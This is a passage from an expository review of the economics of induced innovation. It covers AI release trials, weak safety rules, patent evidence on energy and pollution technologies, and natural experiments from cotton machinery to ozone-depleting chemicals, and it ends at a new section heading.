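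A tax on expected harm would also stop this product, and so would compulsory insurance if the premium reflected the risk. However, insurance may be hard to buy, since major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from their corporate liability policies. The argument for waiting and then imposing liability is therefore strongest for moderate harms that people can trace to a solvent firm.

### Limited release followed by approval

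A regulator can allow a trial instead of banning a technology or leaving its use unrestricted. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can release an algorithm to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. Larger trials are more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but they expose more people to the harm. After the trial, the regulator approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

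Suppose a million people would each gain 10 from an algorithm in each of two periods, and the harm to others per user is either 0 or 40, with equal probability. Expected harm is 20 per user, so releasing the algorithm to everyone at once would lose an expected 10 million in the first period. A trial with 100,000 users that reveals the level of harm loses 1 million on average. If the harm is 0, which happens half the time, the regulator then approves a full release worth 10 million. The trial therefore has an expected net gain of 4 million, compared with zero under a permanent ban.

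Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, so liability can fail even when a developer can pay damages in full. If this developer believes the chance of harm is only 10%, it expects to pay 4 per user in damages and wants to release the algorithm to everyone immediately.

A tax based on the regulator's estimate of the harm would prevent the immediate release. But an optimistic developer would still run too large a trial, because it expects the trial to end in approval 90% of the time, while the regulator expects 50%. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users, the developer's trial is about 3.2 times the best size. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem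 because the regulator can set it without knowing the developer's beliefs.

This result depends on the regulator being able to reverse the trial. If the regulator cannot reverse it, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that it should approve an algorithm when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. This special case does not produce the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, because it leaves no time for evidence to arrive from elsewhere. Koh and Sanguanmoo, whom Guerreiro and colleagues cite, instead support user limits that change as evidence arrives when the regulator is unsure how firms learn.

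Trials also have to reveal the harms that matter. In the model, harm to others is proportional to the number of users, so a small trial can show what a full release would do. But some harms appear only at scale. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, give the example of the painkiller OxyContin, which passed its clinical trials and still led to an epidemic.

Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks. In their model, developers do this when they would suffer enough from the harm themselves, but they run larger trials than the regulator would choose and approve some algorithms that the regulator would withdraw.

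### Regulators who depend on firms for information

Without a trial or other hard evidence, the regulator may have to ask the firms. Callander and Li study an innovation that would replace an existing market and be hard to reverse. The firms know how good it is, but the regulator does not. New entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so their support is weak evidence of its quality. The incumbent already earns money from the existing market, so its support is more credible. But the incumbent supports the innovation only if it expects to win the new market.

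Suppose each firm's version has a 50% chance of being better than the existing product, and the best version takes the whole market. With two firms, at least one version is better 75% of the time, but the incumbent has the winning one only 37.5% of the time. With ten firms, a better version is almost certain, but the incumbent has the best one only 10% of the time. If the regulator is so worried about harm that it will approve only with the incumbent's support, more competition makes approval much less likely.

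Rivalry here leads a cautious regulator to block good technologies for longer, whereas in the bargaining models it usefully gave firms a reason to invent a way to comply. Callander and Li describe how RCA, which dominated AM radio in the 1930s, warned American regulators that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The resulting restrictions delayed FM for well over a decade.

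They suggest three remedies: postponing competition in the new market so that the incumbent has more to gain from that market, increasing competition in the existing market, and allowing takeovers. All three have to work without evidence that the regulator can check. The model does not apply where firms can supply such evidence, so a reliable safety test could remove the problem directly. This is another reason to encourage the invention of safety techniques early, even if the regulator is not ready to require them.

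### Weak rules that lower safety

A regulator who is unsure about harm may prefer to start with a weak rule and tighten it later. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), shows how a weak rule could reduce safety. In its model, one company develops a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each can spend money on performance and safety, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's system, the specialist's finished product or both.

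In the paper's main example, the two have equal costs and split the revenue equally. The table below multiplies the paper's safety units by 100 and sets profits without regulation at 100.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Finished product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 103 | 61 |
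| Finished product must reach 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 130 | 34 |
| Developer must reach 30 and finished product 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 106 | 106 |

Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 50. A minimum of 40 lowers it to 40, because the developer knows the specialist must meet the minimum and stops spending on safety, and the specialist then does only what the law requires. In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation.

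A stronger rule for both companies can raise both safety and profits. Each company would like the other to spend more on safety but cannot trust a promise to do so, and the rule makes that promise binding.

The result depends on the developer investing first and on the specialist being able to do the work the developer leaves. If only the developer can make the system safe, for instance during training, leaving that work to the specialist may produce a system that nobody can legally sell, so the developer has less reason to leave it. The model includes no uncertainty about harm and no choice of date, so it is better evidence about how strict a first rule should be than about when to introduce it. A regulator who still wants to start with a weak minimum can avoid the effect by applying it only to the developer.

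## Statistical studies of prices, regulation and patents

The models described so far assume that inventors respond to prices and rules. Since the 1990s, economists have used patents, shop catalogues and research budgets to estimate how strongly inventors respond.

Comparing inventions before and after a rule is a poor way to tell whether the rule encouraged them. Suppose patents for scrubbers double in the five years after a government requires them. The rule may have attracted inventors, but an advance in chemistry or a change in patent law could have had the same effect. The regulator may even have chosen the date because engineers expected cheaper scrubbers soon, in which case expected progress prompted the rule. Statistical studies try to exclude such explanations by controlling for other influences, or by comparing firms that the same event affected to different degrees. The next section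 covers sudden outside shocks, which allow cleaner comparisons.

### Measuring the direction of invention

Most studies count patents, because patent offices sort inventions into narrow categories. Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, picked out energy inventions from more than 50,000 American subclasses. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, notes that these subclasses separate devices that remove nitrogen oxides from those that remove sulphur dioxide, while American figures on research spending combine all air pollution control. Economists usually date a patent by its application, since applications closely follow research. Patents also cite earlier patents. Applicants list the relevant ones they know of and an examiner corrects the list, so a frequently cited patent was probably useful to later inventors.

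Patents vary widely in value, and most are worth little. Firms also keep some inventions secret, and their willingness to patent changes over time. Domestic applications in the United States fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, then recovered to 59,032 by 1990. Popp uses each field's share of the total because a change in patent law should affect most fields alike, whereas a change in energy prices should not. The share of a field with a steady 100 patents a year would have risen by 74% between 1971 and 1985 because the total fell.

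The strictness of a rule is harder to measure. Popp, Newell and Jaffe (2010), in *Energy, the Environment, and Technological Change*, explain that the ideal measure would be the implicit price a rule puts on pollution, which nobody observes directly. Many studies use firms' spending on pollution control instead. But if an invention cuts the price of a scrubber from $50 million to $30 million, spending falls by 40% and the rule appears weaker, even though it is as strict as before.

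### Air conditioners and water heaters

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied products instead of patents in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999). They collected prices and features, mainly from the Sears catalogue, for 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters sold between 1958 and 1993. They adjusted each price for changes in manufacturers' costs, then estimated how much more it cost to make a model that used less energy. In 1975, a 10% cut in energy use added about 4% to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12% for a central one and 40% for a water heater.

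These estimates made it possible to separate new technology from substitution, which Hicks had thought nobody could do. New technology can make all models cheaper, or it can make energy saving cheaper relative to other features. Substitution occurs when manufacturers respond to expensive energy by selling more of the efficient models they already know how to make.

Energy prices had no clear effect on the overall pace of progress, but they did affect its direction for air conditioners. For room air conditioners, a 10% rise in electricity prices reduced the extra cost of saving energy by about 10%. Water heaters showed no such effect.

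Congress passed minimum efficiency standards in 1987, which took effect for room air conditioners and water heaters in 1990. Manufacturers began improving efficiency before the deadline, and it rose about 2% a year faster between 1987 and 1990 than it otherwise would have. The next table shows how much of the change in efficiency between 1973 and 1993 Newell and colleagues attribute to prices and to standards. The parts do not add up exactly because the effects interact. The figures for central air conditioners stop in 1988, before their standards took effect.

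| Rise in average energy efficiency | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Due to energy prices | 8.2% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Due to efficiency standards | 7.1% | – | 7.6% |
| Due to neither | 12.7% | 36.8% | −1.1% |

Energy prices therefore explain between a quarter and a half of the improvement, though the estimate for room air conditioners has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Much of the progress in air conditioners would apparently have happened anyway, which is a reason to delay a mandate. But the "neither" row covers everything the study could not explain, including any effect of government research.

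The estimate for standards is weak evidence that rules cause invention, which a technology-forcing mandate depends on. The variable for the standards counts up from 1987 to 1990, so it would also pick up anything else that changed steadily in those years. Average efficiency also rises when shops stop selling the worst models, even if nobody invents anything. Newell and colleagues believe this was the main effect, although some new and more efficient models appeared.

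Labels showing energy use may also have made efficiency more responsive to energy prices. The efficiency of room air conditioners and water heaters showed no clear response to energy prices until the government required labels, after which it responded about as much as theory predicts. Central air conditioners responded strongly without labels, so the labels may not fully explain the change. If they do, a regulator could cheaply strengthen the effect of a price by showing buyers what they will save.

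### Energy patents after the oil crises

Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), the published version of the 1999 draft, estimates how American patenting in 11 energy technologies responded to energy prices. The change was most striking in solar energy, where inventors filed 10 successful patent applications in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The increase looks partly like a response to the Arab oil embargo, but some of it probably started earlier, because the embargo began only in October 1973.

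Over all 11 technologies, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases their share of patents by about 3.5%. Popp assumes that inventors predict future prices from past ones, and estimates that each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the next year's. If a price rise is permanent, the share of the full response that has arrived after n years is

1 − 0.829^n.

The response is 17% complete after one year, 61% after five and 85% after ten. The median lag is 3.7 years and the mean is 4.9, though Popp swaps the two labels. In this model, the delay arises because inventors are slow to believe that a price rise will last. A rule with a fixed date could therefore work faster than a price rise if firms trusted the regulator, and slower if they expected a waiver.

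Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that this happened because research on a single problem gets harder as inventors use up the best ideas. Later energy patents were less likely to be cited, which suggests that they gave other inventors less to build on. To allow for this, Popp measures the stock of knowledge by counting past patents, giving more weight to those cited more often. A richer stock of knowledge leads to more invention.

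The estimate depends heavily on this measure. When Popp replaces it with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appear to reduce invention. Popp argues that the trend is misleading because good ideas run out fastest when research is busiest, which is also when prices are high. That is plausible, but an estimate that changes sign when one control is replaced deserves some caution. Ley, Stucki and Woerter also found a positive relationship between energy prices and invention. In their study of industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years, 10% higher energy prices over the previous five years were associated with 3.4% more green patents.

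The inventions seem to have been worth the research spending. In other work that Popp summarises, the median energy patent saved energy-intensive industries $14.5 million in the long run, while those industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. Popp also estimates that new inventions account for about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise, and substitution accounts for the rest.

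More patents do not always mean better technology. Before 1990, most new coal-fired power stations in the United States had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Inventors patented more scrubber improvements under this rule than under the tradable permits that followed, but the improvements only made scrubbers cheaper to run, because stations gained nothing by removing more than 90%. After Congress introduced permits in 1990, new knowledge raised the share of pollution that scrubbers removed by about 1.7% a year. In 1995, the first year of trading, power companies installed 11 new scrubbers that removed at least 95%.

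### Clean and dirty patents in the car industry

Energy prices in a single country change alongside many other things, so their effect on patenting is hard to isolate. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem by comparing car makers. Fuel prices change differently for each firm because countries change their fuel taxes at different times and each firm depends more on some countries than on others.

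Aghion and colleagues classify patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they count only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. This leaves 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions from more than 3,400 companies and individuals.

They then calculate a separate fuel price for each firm. If a firm filed 20 of its early patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices count for two thirds and German prices for one third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The weights use only patents from before 1986, so inventions made during the period analysed, 1986 to 2005, cannot affect them. The method also removes the effect of anything that affected all firms equally in a given year, such as the world oil price.

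| Approximate effect of 10% more of each | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +9.7% | −5.7% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +3.1% | 0.0% |
| The firm's own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean patents in countries where its inventors work | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty patents in those countries | −1.7% | +1.5% |

Higher fuel prices move research from dirty to clean technology, as the growth models predict. Firms also tend to continue with whatever they and their neighbours have worked on before, which is evidence of path dependence. This path dependence looks weaker than in the growth model with close substitutes, where a technology that is ahead pulls further ahead. If a firm and its neighbours all double their stocks of dirty patents, the firm's dirty patenting rises by about 63% and its clean patenting falls by about 2%. Because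 dirty patenting rises proportionally less than the stock, a lead should gradually shrink unless something else sustains it. The comparison with the model is approximate, since a stock of patents is not the same as the productivity of a technology.

Countries that raised fuel taxes may also have discouraged pollution in other ways. Aghion and colleagues check for this using electricity prices, and find that higher electricity prices are associated with fewer clean patents. That makes sense if running costs matter, since most clean cars need electricity. General concern about the climate is unlikely to explain why clean patents rise with fuel prices but fall with electricity prices.

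In another check, Aghion and colleagues use only data from 1991 onward. Their preferred method still shows that a 10% higher fuel price raises clean patenting by about 8%, but two alternative methods show no increase. All three show a fall in dirty patents, though it is not always statistically significant. The evidence that expensive fuel discourages research on conventional engines is therefore more robust than the evidence that it encourages research on electric ones.

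The study also measures policy directly. Limits on exhaust pollutants, scored on an index from 0 to 5, had almost no estimated effect on clean patents, but the estimate is so imprecise that a one-point increase could have reduced these patents by a quarter or raised them by a third. Car makers could also meet such limits by cleaning the exhaust of petrol engines, so the result is poor evidence about a rule that requires electric cars. Government research subsidies had no clear effect on clean patents either, but they increased patents for more efficient petrol and diesel engines, which is where most of the money went.

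### The Porter hypothesis

Economists distinguish two forms of the Porter hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter. The weak form is that rules spur invention, and the strong form is that these inventions save firms more than the rules cost them. If a rule costs a firm $10 million and leads to an invention that saves it $4 million, only the weak form holds.

Jaffe and Palmer tested the weak form in 1997 with data on American industries from 1974 to 1991. According to Popp, they found that 10% more spending on pollution control was associated with about 1.5% more spending on research. They found no effect on patents, but they counted all of an industry's patents, so a few extra scrubber patents would hardly show in the total.

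Studies of narrower categories find stronger effects. Popp and colleagues report that Lanjouw and Mody found environmental patents increased with spending on pollution control in the United States, Japan and Germany. Popp later found that patents for controlling sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides rose significantly in the same three countries after governments regulated those pollutants. These results support the weak form, but firms may simply have moved researchers from other projects, which would also fit Jaffe and Palmer's finding that total patents did not change.

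*Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 200 empirical papers. With few exceptions, these papers find that patenting increases with higher energy prices, carbon prices and policies that create markets for particular technologies. The review also finds that the cost of almost every technology falls as people install more of it. However, the patent studies rarely measure whether the inventions lowered costs, and the cost studies often cannot establish how much of the fall in cost was caused by the added installation, since lower costs also lead people to install more.

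The strong form has much less support. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined the results of 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect on competitiveness. Positive effects were more likely in studies of regions or countries than in studies of firms or industries, possibly because a rule can help a country's equipment makers while hurting the firms that must buy the equipment. A regulator can reasonably expect a rule to encourage some invention, but should not count on the rule paying for itself.

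Even the basic theory fails some tests. Cowan, Lee and Shumway (2015), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and U.S. Public Agricultural Research*, found little support for the idea that the relative prices of farm inputs determine what public researchers work on. Public researchers do not profit when an invention saves an expensive input, so the finding is weaker evidence against the theory for private firms. It does suggest that a government that relies on public laboratories should direct their research explicitly instead of leaving it to respond to prices.

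### Early and late rules

None of these studies measures how the effects of a rule would differ if it were imposed earlier or later. To do so, economists would need similar places that adopted the same rule at different times, for reasons unrelated to how fast the technology was improving. Such cases are hard to find because governments often regulate once they see that a solution is close. Early rules would then seem to work better than if governments had chosen the dates at random. Patents show only that somebody thought an idea was worth protecting, so economists would also need to track the cost of compliance.

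The estimated lags give a rough idea of how much notice inventors need. Assume that firms respond to the announcement of a scrubber rule as they would to a permanent rise in energy prices, and that they need two years to turn an invention into a product. Newell and colleagues cite a similar time for redesigning a single appliance. With five years' notice, only inventions from the first three years would reach the market before the deadline, and by the end of the third year inventors would have made only 43% of their eventual response. Stations would have to buy scrubbers before most of the extra research had produced anything they could use.

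## Natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some inventors but not others, much as a planned trial would. It can help separate the effect of a price or a rule from other influences on invention. Economists look for sudden shocks that the industry did not cause and legal thresholds that divide otherwise similar firms.

Suppose a government unexpectedly requires scrubbers, and scrubber patents rise from 20 to 50 a year. Over the same period, patents for boilers, which the rule does not affect, rise from 100 to 150. If scrubber patents would also have grown by half without the rule, they would have reached 30, so the rule accounts for the other 20. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the event. Researchers usually check whether their trends matched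 before it.

Economists can also compare firms just above and just below a legal threshold. If a rule applies only to power stations above 50 megawatts, the owners of 49-megawatt and 51-megawatt stations are probably alike in most other ways. The comparison is not valid if owners build smaller stations to escape the rule, though economists can study the avoidance itself.

### Cotton, vaccines and carbon

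Before the American Civil War, British mills bought about three quarters of their raw cotton from the American South. After the Union navy began to blockade Southern ports in 1861, the mills turned to India, whose share of British cotton imports rose from 17% in 1860 to 74% in 1862. Indian cotton was dirtier, and its small seeds clung to the fibre. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) examines how inventors responded.

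Three kinds of machine mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and carding machines, which remove dirt. Hanlon compares British patents for these machines with patents for 19 other technologies used to prepare and spin cotton. During the war, patents for the machines suited to Indian cotton roughly tripled relative to the others. The inventions also seem to have worked, as Hanlon estimates that the share of Indian cotton that mills wasted fell from 22% in 1862 to between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–1868.

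Hicks would have expected inventors to economise on American cotton because it had become scarce. They did so by improving machines for Indian cotton, a more plentiful substitute. This fits the market size effect in the growth models. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as a more plentiful good normally does. Its relative price began to recover in October 1862 and reached its pre-war level in 1863. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which attracted little research, stayed relatively cheap.

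The affected group has only three kinds of machine, so a few unrelated inventions could distort the result. It remains statistically significant under Hanlon's most cautious method, but only barely. Hanlon also cannot rule out learning by doing, since manufacturers may have improved these machines because they were building more of them. That would be a reason to enforce a rule early, not just announce it. Mill owners also could not ask for a waiver from the blockade, as they could from a rule, so the estimate leaves out the commitment problem.

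Governments have deliberately enlarged the market for some vaccines. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studies three policies that increased the use of existing vaccines. Healthcare Economist's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Vaccine Policy on R&D* describes two of them: in 1991 American health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Finkelstein compares vaccines for the affected diseases with vaccines for other diseases, and finds that the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines.

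An earlier version of the study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, estimates that each extra dollar of annual vaccine sales attracted 5 to 6 cents of investment in vaccine development. Finkelstein concludes that, for several diseases, the extra innovation cost society more than it was worth, although the amounts were small. This can happen when a company profits by taking customers from an existing vaccine without offering a much better one. For one disease, the benefits of new vaccines exceeded those of vaccinating more people with the old one. The main doubt is whether officials chose diseases for which better vaccines were already on the way.

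The European Union's carbon market requires the owners of large industrial sites to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Because the market covers sites and not whole companies, it can regulate one company but not a similar one. Suppose it covers boilers above 20 megawatts. A company with one 30-megawatt boiler needs permits, while a company with two 15-megawatt boilers does not, even if both emit the same amount. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) uses these coverage rules to compare regulated companies with unregulated ones, and finds that the market increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among regulated companies.

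Low-carbon patenting in Europe as a whole rose by only about 1%, which suggests that regulated companies produce roughly a tenth of these patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre find no effect on other companies. This fits poorly with the theory, since equipment makers should also profit from inventing cheaper ways to comply. Low permit prices may be part of the reason. The comparison is less informative about the largest polluters, because nearly all of them own at least one site big enough to need permits, so there are few similar unregulated companies to compare them with.

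### Radiation scanners and ozone-depleting chemicals

Two studies directly examine inventions that reduce harm. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during computed tomography (CT) brain scans, which combine many X-rays into a detailed image. Over the next two years, the *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on the risks of medical radiation. Congress discussed a bill to certify the people who operate such machines but never passed it. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) therefore mainly measures how manufacturers responded to fear of accidents, although regulators also urged them to improve their machines.

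Galasso and Luo compare eight categories of patents that concern radiation risk, such as shielding and dose control, with 132 categories covering other features of the same kinds of device. From 2010 to 2015, patenting in the risk-reducing categories was about 110% higher than expected from the comparison categories. The absolute increase was small, about 14 extra patents a year across all eight categories.

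The comparison could exaggerate the increase because the same companies work on both kinds of feature. If a company moves an engineer from image quality to dose control, one patent count rises and the other falls, so the difference between them grows by more than safety research does. In this case, 37 organisations hold 87% of the risk-reducing patents and 68% of the others. Galasso and Luo therefore try more distant comparison groups, including ultrasound scanners and medical implants, and find increases of 56% to 87%. When they compare with implants and exclude every organisation that patents in both fields, the increase is 36% and only weakly significant. A rise in safety research seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

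Other evidence suggests that buyers wanted safer machines. After 2010, doctors ordered about 20% fewer high-radiation scans for Medicare patients, relative to other scans. Hospitals and clinics nevertheless became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Manufacturers also applied to sell about 30% more radiation scanners than expected from the comparison, and the increase came from products whose application summaries mentioned radiation dose.

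*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) comes closer to testing a mandate. It studies the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut the use of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The paper counts American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 possible CFC substitutes, and compares them with counts for 28 other industrial chemicals that are unrelated to ozone and had followed similar trends before 1987.

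After the agreement, patents mentioning the average substitute rose by almost 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles rose by 576%. These figures count a patent three times if it mentions three substitutes. Dugoua also treats all 14 substitutes as a single group and compares them with a weighted mix of other chemicals that matches their earlier history. This method gives smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 177% for articles. These estimates seem the better guide because they count each document once.

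They are also easier to reconcile with the earlier evidence on prices. One forecast was that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500% to 1,000%. If that forecast was right, each 10% rise in price increased patenting by about 1.4% to 2.7%, somewhat less than Popp found for energy.

Monthly patent counts rose gradually after governments signed the agreement, which suggests that companies had not already invented the substitutes and kept them secret until the agreement made them valuable. Dugoua reasons that such companies would have rushed to file before their rivals, causing a spike in patents. Within weeks of the signing, the two most active companies, DuPont and Allied, did file some patents that later inventors cited often, so they may have had a head start. Of the companies that patented substitutes after the agreement, 87% had not done so before.

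Public alarm about the ozone layer could also have driven the research, since scientists linked CFCs to the hole over Antarctica in March 1988. But patents also rose sharply for nearly all of the six substitutes with purely industrial uses, which consumers would hardly notice. A more serious limitation for judging an early mandate is that the estimates include the effects of everything that followed the agreement, including national laws and the stricter limits governments adopted in 1990 and 1992. They do not show how much research the first announcement alone would have prompted.

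### A threshold that discourages innovation

French labour law imposes several duties on a firm when it reaches 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. A firm with 49 employees may therefore hesitate to develop a product that would require it to hire more people. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) tests this with data on more than 180,000 French firms between 1994 and 2007.

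The share of firms that hold patents generally rises with firm size, but it drops just below 50 employees. Above that threshold it rises again, though less steeply than among smaller firms. This pattern alone doesn't prove that the law discourages invention, because firms that choose to stay just below 50 employees may be less ambitious anyway.

Aghion and colleagues therefore also look at how firms respond when foreign demand for their products grows. A French firm that already exported cars to China, for instance, gained a larger market when Chinese demand rose, regardless of its own ambitions. In one version of the estimate, a market that is 10% larger increases patenting by about 1.4% in most exporting manufacturers but reduces it by about 3.7% in those with 45 to 49 employees. The second figure is imprecise, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant and remains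 so when the researchers allow each firm its own trend.

The study's evidence for a 5.7% national loss of innovation is much weaker than its evidence that firms near the threshold hold back. The loss comes from a model in which the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profit and lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. In an earlier version, Aghion and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the loss to firms innovating less, and the rest to there being fewer large firms and entrants. The size of the tax depends on how much less steeply patenting rises with employment above the threshold than below it. Aghion and colleagues estimate the slope at 1.71 above the threshold and 1.80 below it, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.11, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

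The rules reduce the number of minor inventions but have no clear effect on major ones. Suppose the duties cost a firm €100,000 a year. A firm with 49 employees would no longer gain from developing an invention that adds €60,000 to its profits and takes it to 52 employees, but it would still gain from one that adds €1 million and takes it to 200. The rules also shift patenting towards labour-saving machines, which let a firm produce more without hiring.

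### Redirecting research and reducing it

The French rules changed the direction of research and reduced the total amount. The studies of cotton, scanners and ozone mainly measure direction, because they compare one kind of invention with another. In the hypothetical industry below, safety patents double relative to other patents in every case, but the effect on total invention varies.

| | Safety patents | Other patents | Total |
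|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| After, if firms hire new researchers | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| After, if safety work displaces some other research | 36 | 180 | 216 |
| After, if firms also cut their research budgets | 30 | 150 | 180 |

Researchers who looked for a loss of other inventions mostly did not find one. Calel and Dechezleprêtre report no crowding out. The consultancy Swiss Economics, summarizing their study, reports that the effect on other patents was an increase of 0.8%, or 541 patents. Patents for other features of radiation scanners remained stable after the accidents, and total patenting on preparing and spinning cotton rose during the Civil War. These findings do not show that research increased across the whole economy, because some of the inventors may have come from other fields.

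Galasso and Luo offer a theory of when total research rises. Some products perform better but carry more risk, while others are safer but slower or less precise. When buyers worry more about risk, safer products become more profitable to develop and riskier ones less profitable. Total research is likely to rise if existing products are much less safe than science allows, because many safer products are left to develop. If products are already almost as safe as science allows, the main effect is to discourage work on risky ones. CT scanners had plenty of room for improvement, since a different way of processing the images could cut the radiation dose by up to 90%.

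This helps explain why the French rules had such a different effect. A manufacturer can profit by inventing a scanner that uses less radiation or a chemical that spares the ozone layer, but a firm that must set up a works council cannot invent a cheaper one. It can avoid the cost mainly by employing fewer people or by not growing. The rules may still benefit workers, but they create little demand for inventions that would make compliance cheaper.

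A pollution mandate that exempted small firms could encourage innovation but discourage growth. If only companies with at least 50 employees had to install scrubbers, scrubber manufacturers would have a reason to improve their products, but a power company with 49 employees would have a reason not to expand. The regulator could weaken that disincentive by basing the exemption on something companies cannot easily adjust, or by phasing in the duty as they grow. Applying the rule to every company would remove the threshold, but it would burden the firms that can least afford to comply.

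### How quickly inventors responded

Inventors responded within a few years in the three cases where the studies trace the timing, and they started from techniques that already existed.

| | When patents clearly rose | What inventors started from |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton machinery | Within the first year of the war, with a peak in the third | Existing machines for cleaning and carding cotton |
| Radiation scanners | A little over three years after the accidents became public | Existing scanners and a method from the 1970s |
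| Ozone substitutes | Two years after the agreement | Chemicals that scientists had known for decades |

In the cotton industry, the quickest inventions modified machines that British firms already understood. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer, received orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Gins took longer, partly because the patents often described entirely new machines and British firms had little experience making gins. Dobson & Barlow apparently made none before the war, then sold four designs in four years. Gin patents peaked in 1863 and 1864, after those for the other machines.

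The response was also temporary. Before the war, machines suited to Indian cotton accounted for about 4–6% of the patents Hanlon studied. Their share rose to more than 15% at the peak but fell back to about 6% by 1867. A growth model with strong path dependence would predict a longer-lasting shift. Hanlon sees some sign that research continued after the pressure eased, but not for long. This is discouraging for a regulator who hopes a brief rule will permanently redirect research.

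Scanner manufacturers first responded by adding simple safeguards, such as displays of the radiation dose and alerts when it was too high. Their trade association published a standard for dose checks in October 2010, a year after the accidents became public. Manufacturers then made a larger change by adopting iterative reconstruction, which starts with a rough image and repeatedly improves it, allowing a much lower dose. Engineers had introduced it in the 1970s but shelved it because it needed too much computing. General Electric and Siemens, the two largest manufacturers, added it to their products in 2010, while Hitachi, a smaller one, took until 2015. New products appeared before the rise in patents became clear, so a patent count alone would make the industry's response look slower than it was.

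The CFC substitutes also needed a lot of work because, as Dugoua describes them, they were known molecules that were new to the industry. Chemists had patented processes involving such molecules as early as the 1930s, and companies already produced two of the 14 substitutes. But engineers still had to find out whether the others were toxic, learn to make them cheaply in large quantities and adapt the equipment that used CFCs.

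Vaccine developers seem to have relied even more on existing ideas. *Health Policy and Technological Change* finds an increase in clinical trials, the last stage of development, but not in patents or laboratory work. The guaranteed market encouraged companies to finish vaccines already in development, but the study gives no evidence that it led them to look for fundamentally new ones.

These cases suggest that five years' notice is more likely to be enough for the scrubber rule if engineers already have a promising design that nobody has paid them to finish. They give little reason to think five years is enough if engineers must first discover how a scrubber could work. Before choosing a date, the regulator should therefore ask engineers which designs they have shelved and why.

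The history of iterative reconstruction shows how much the answer can depend on the date. Early computers took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice with this method, compared with 30 seconds for the standard one. A similar scare in 1980 would probably have produced dose alerts and better training, but not a practical way to cut the dose so sharply. By 2009, advances in computing unrelated to radiation safety had made the method usable, though still slower than the standard one. Yet manufacturers invested heavily in it only after the accidents gave their customers a reason to want it.

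## Case histories of mandates set before the technology was ready

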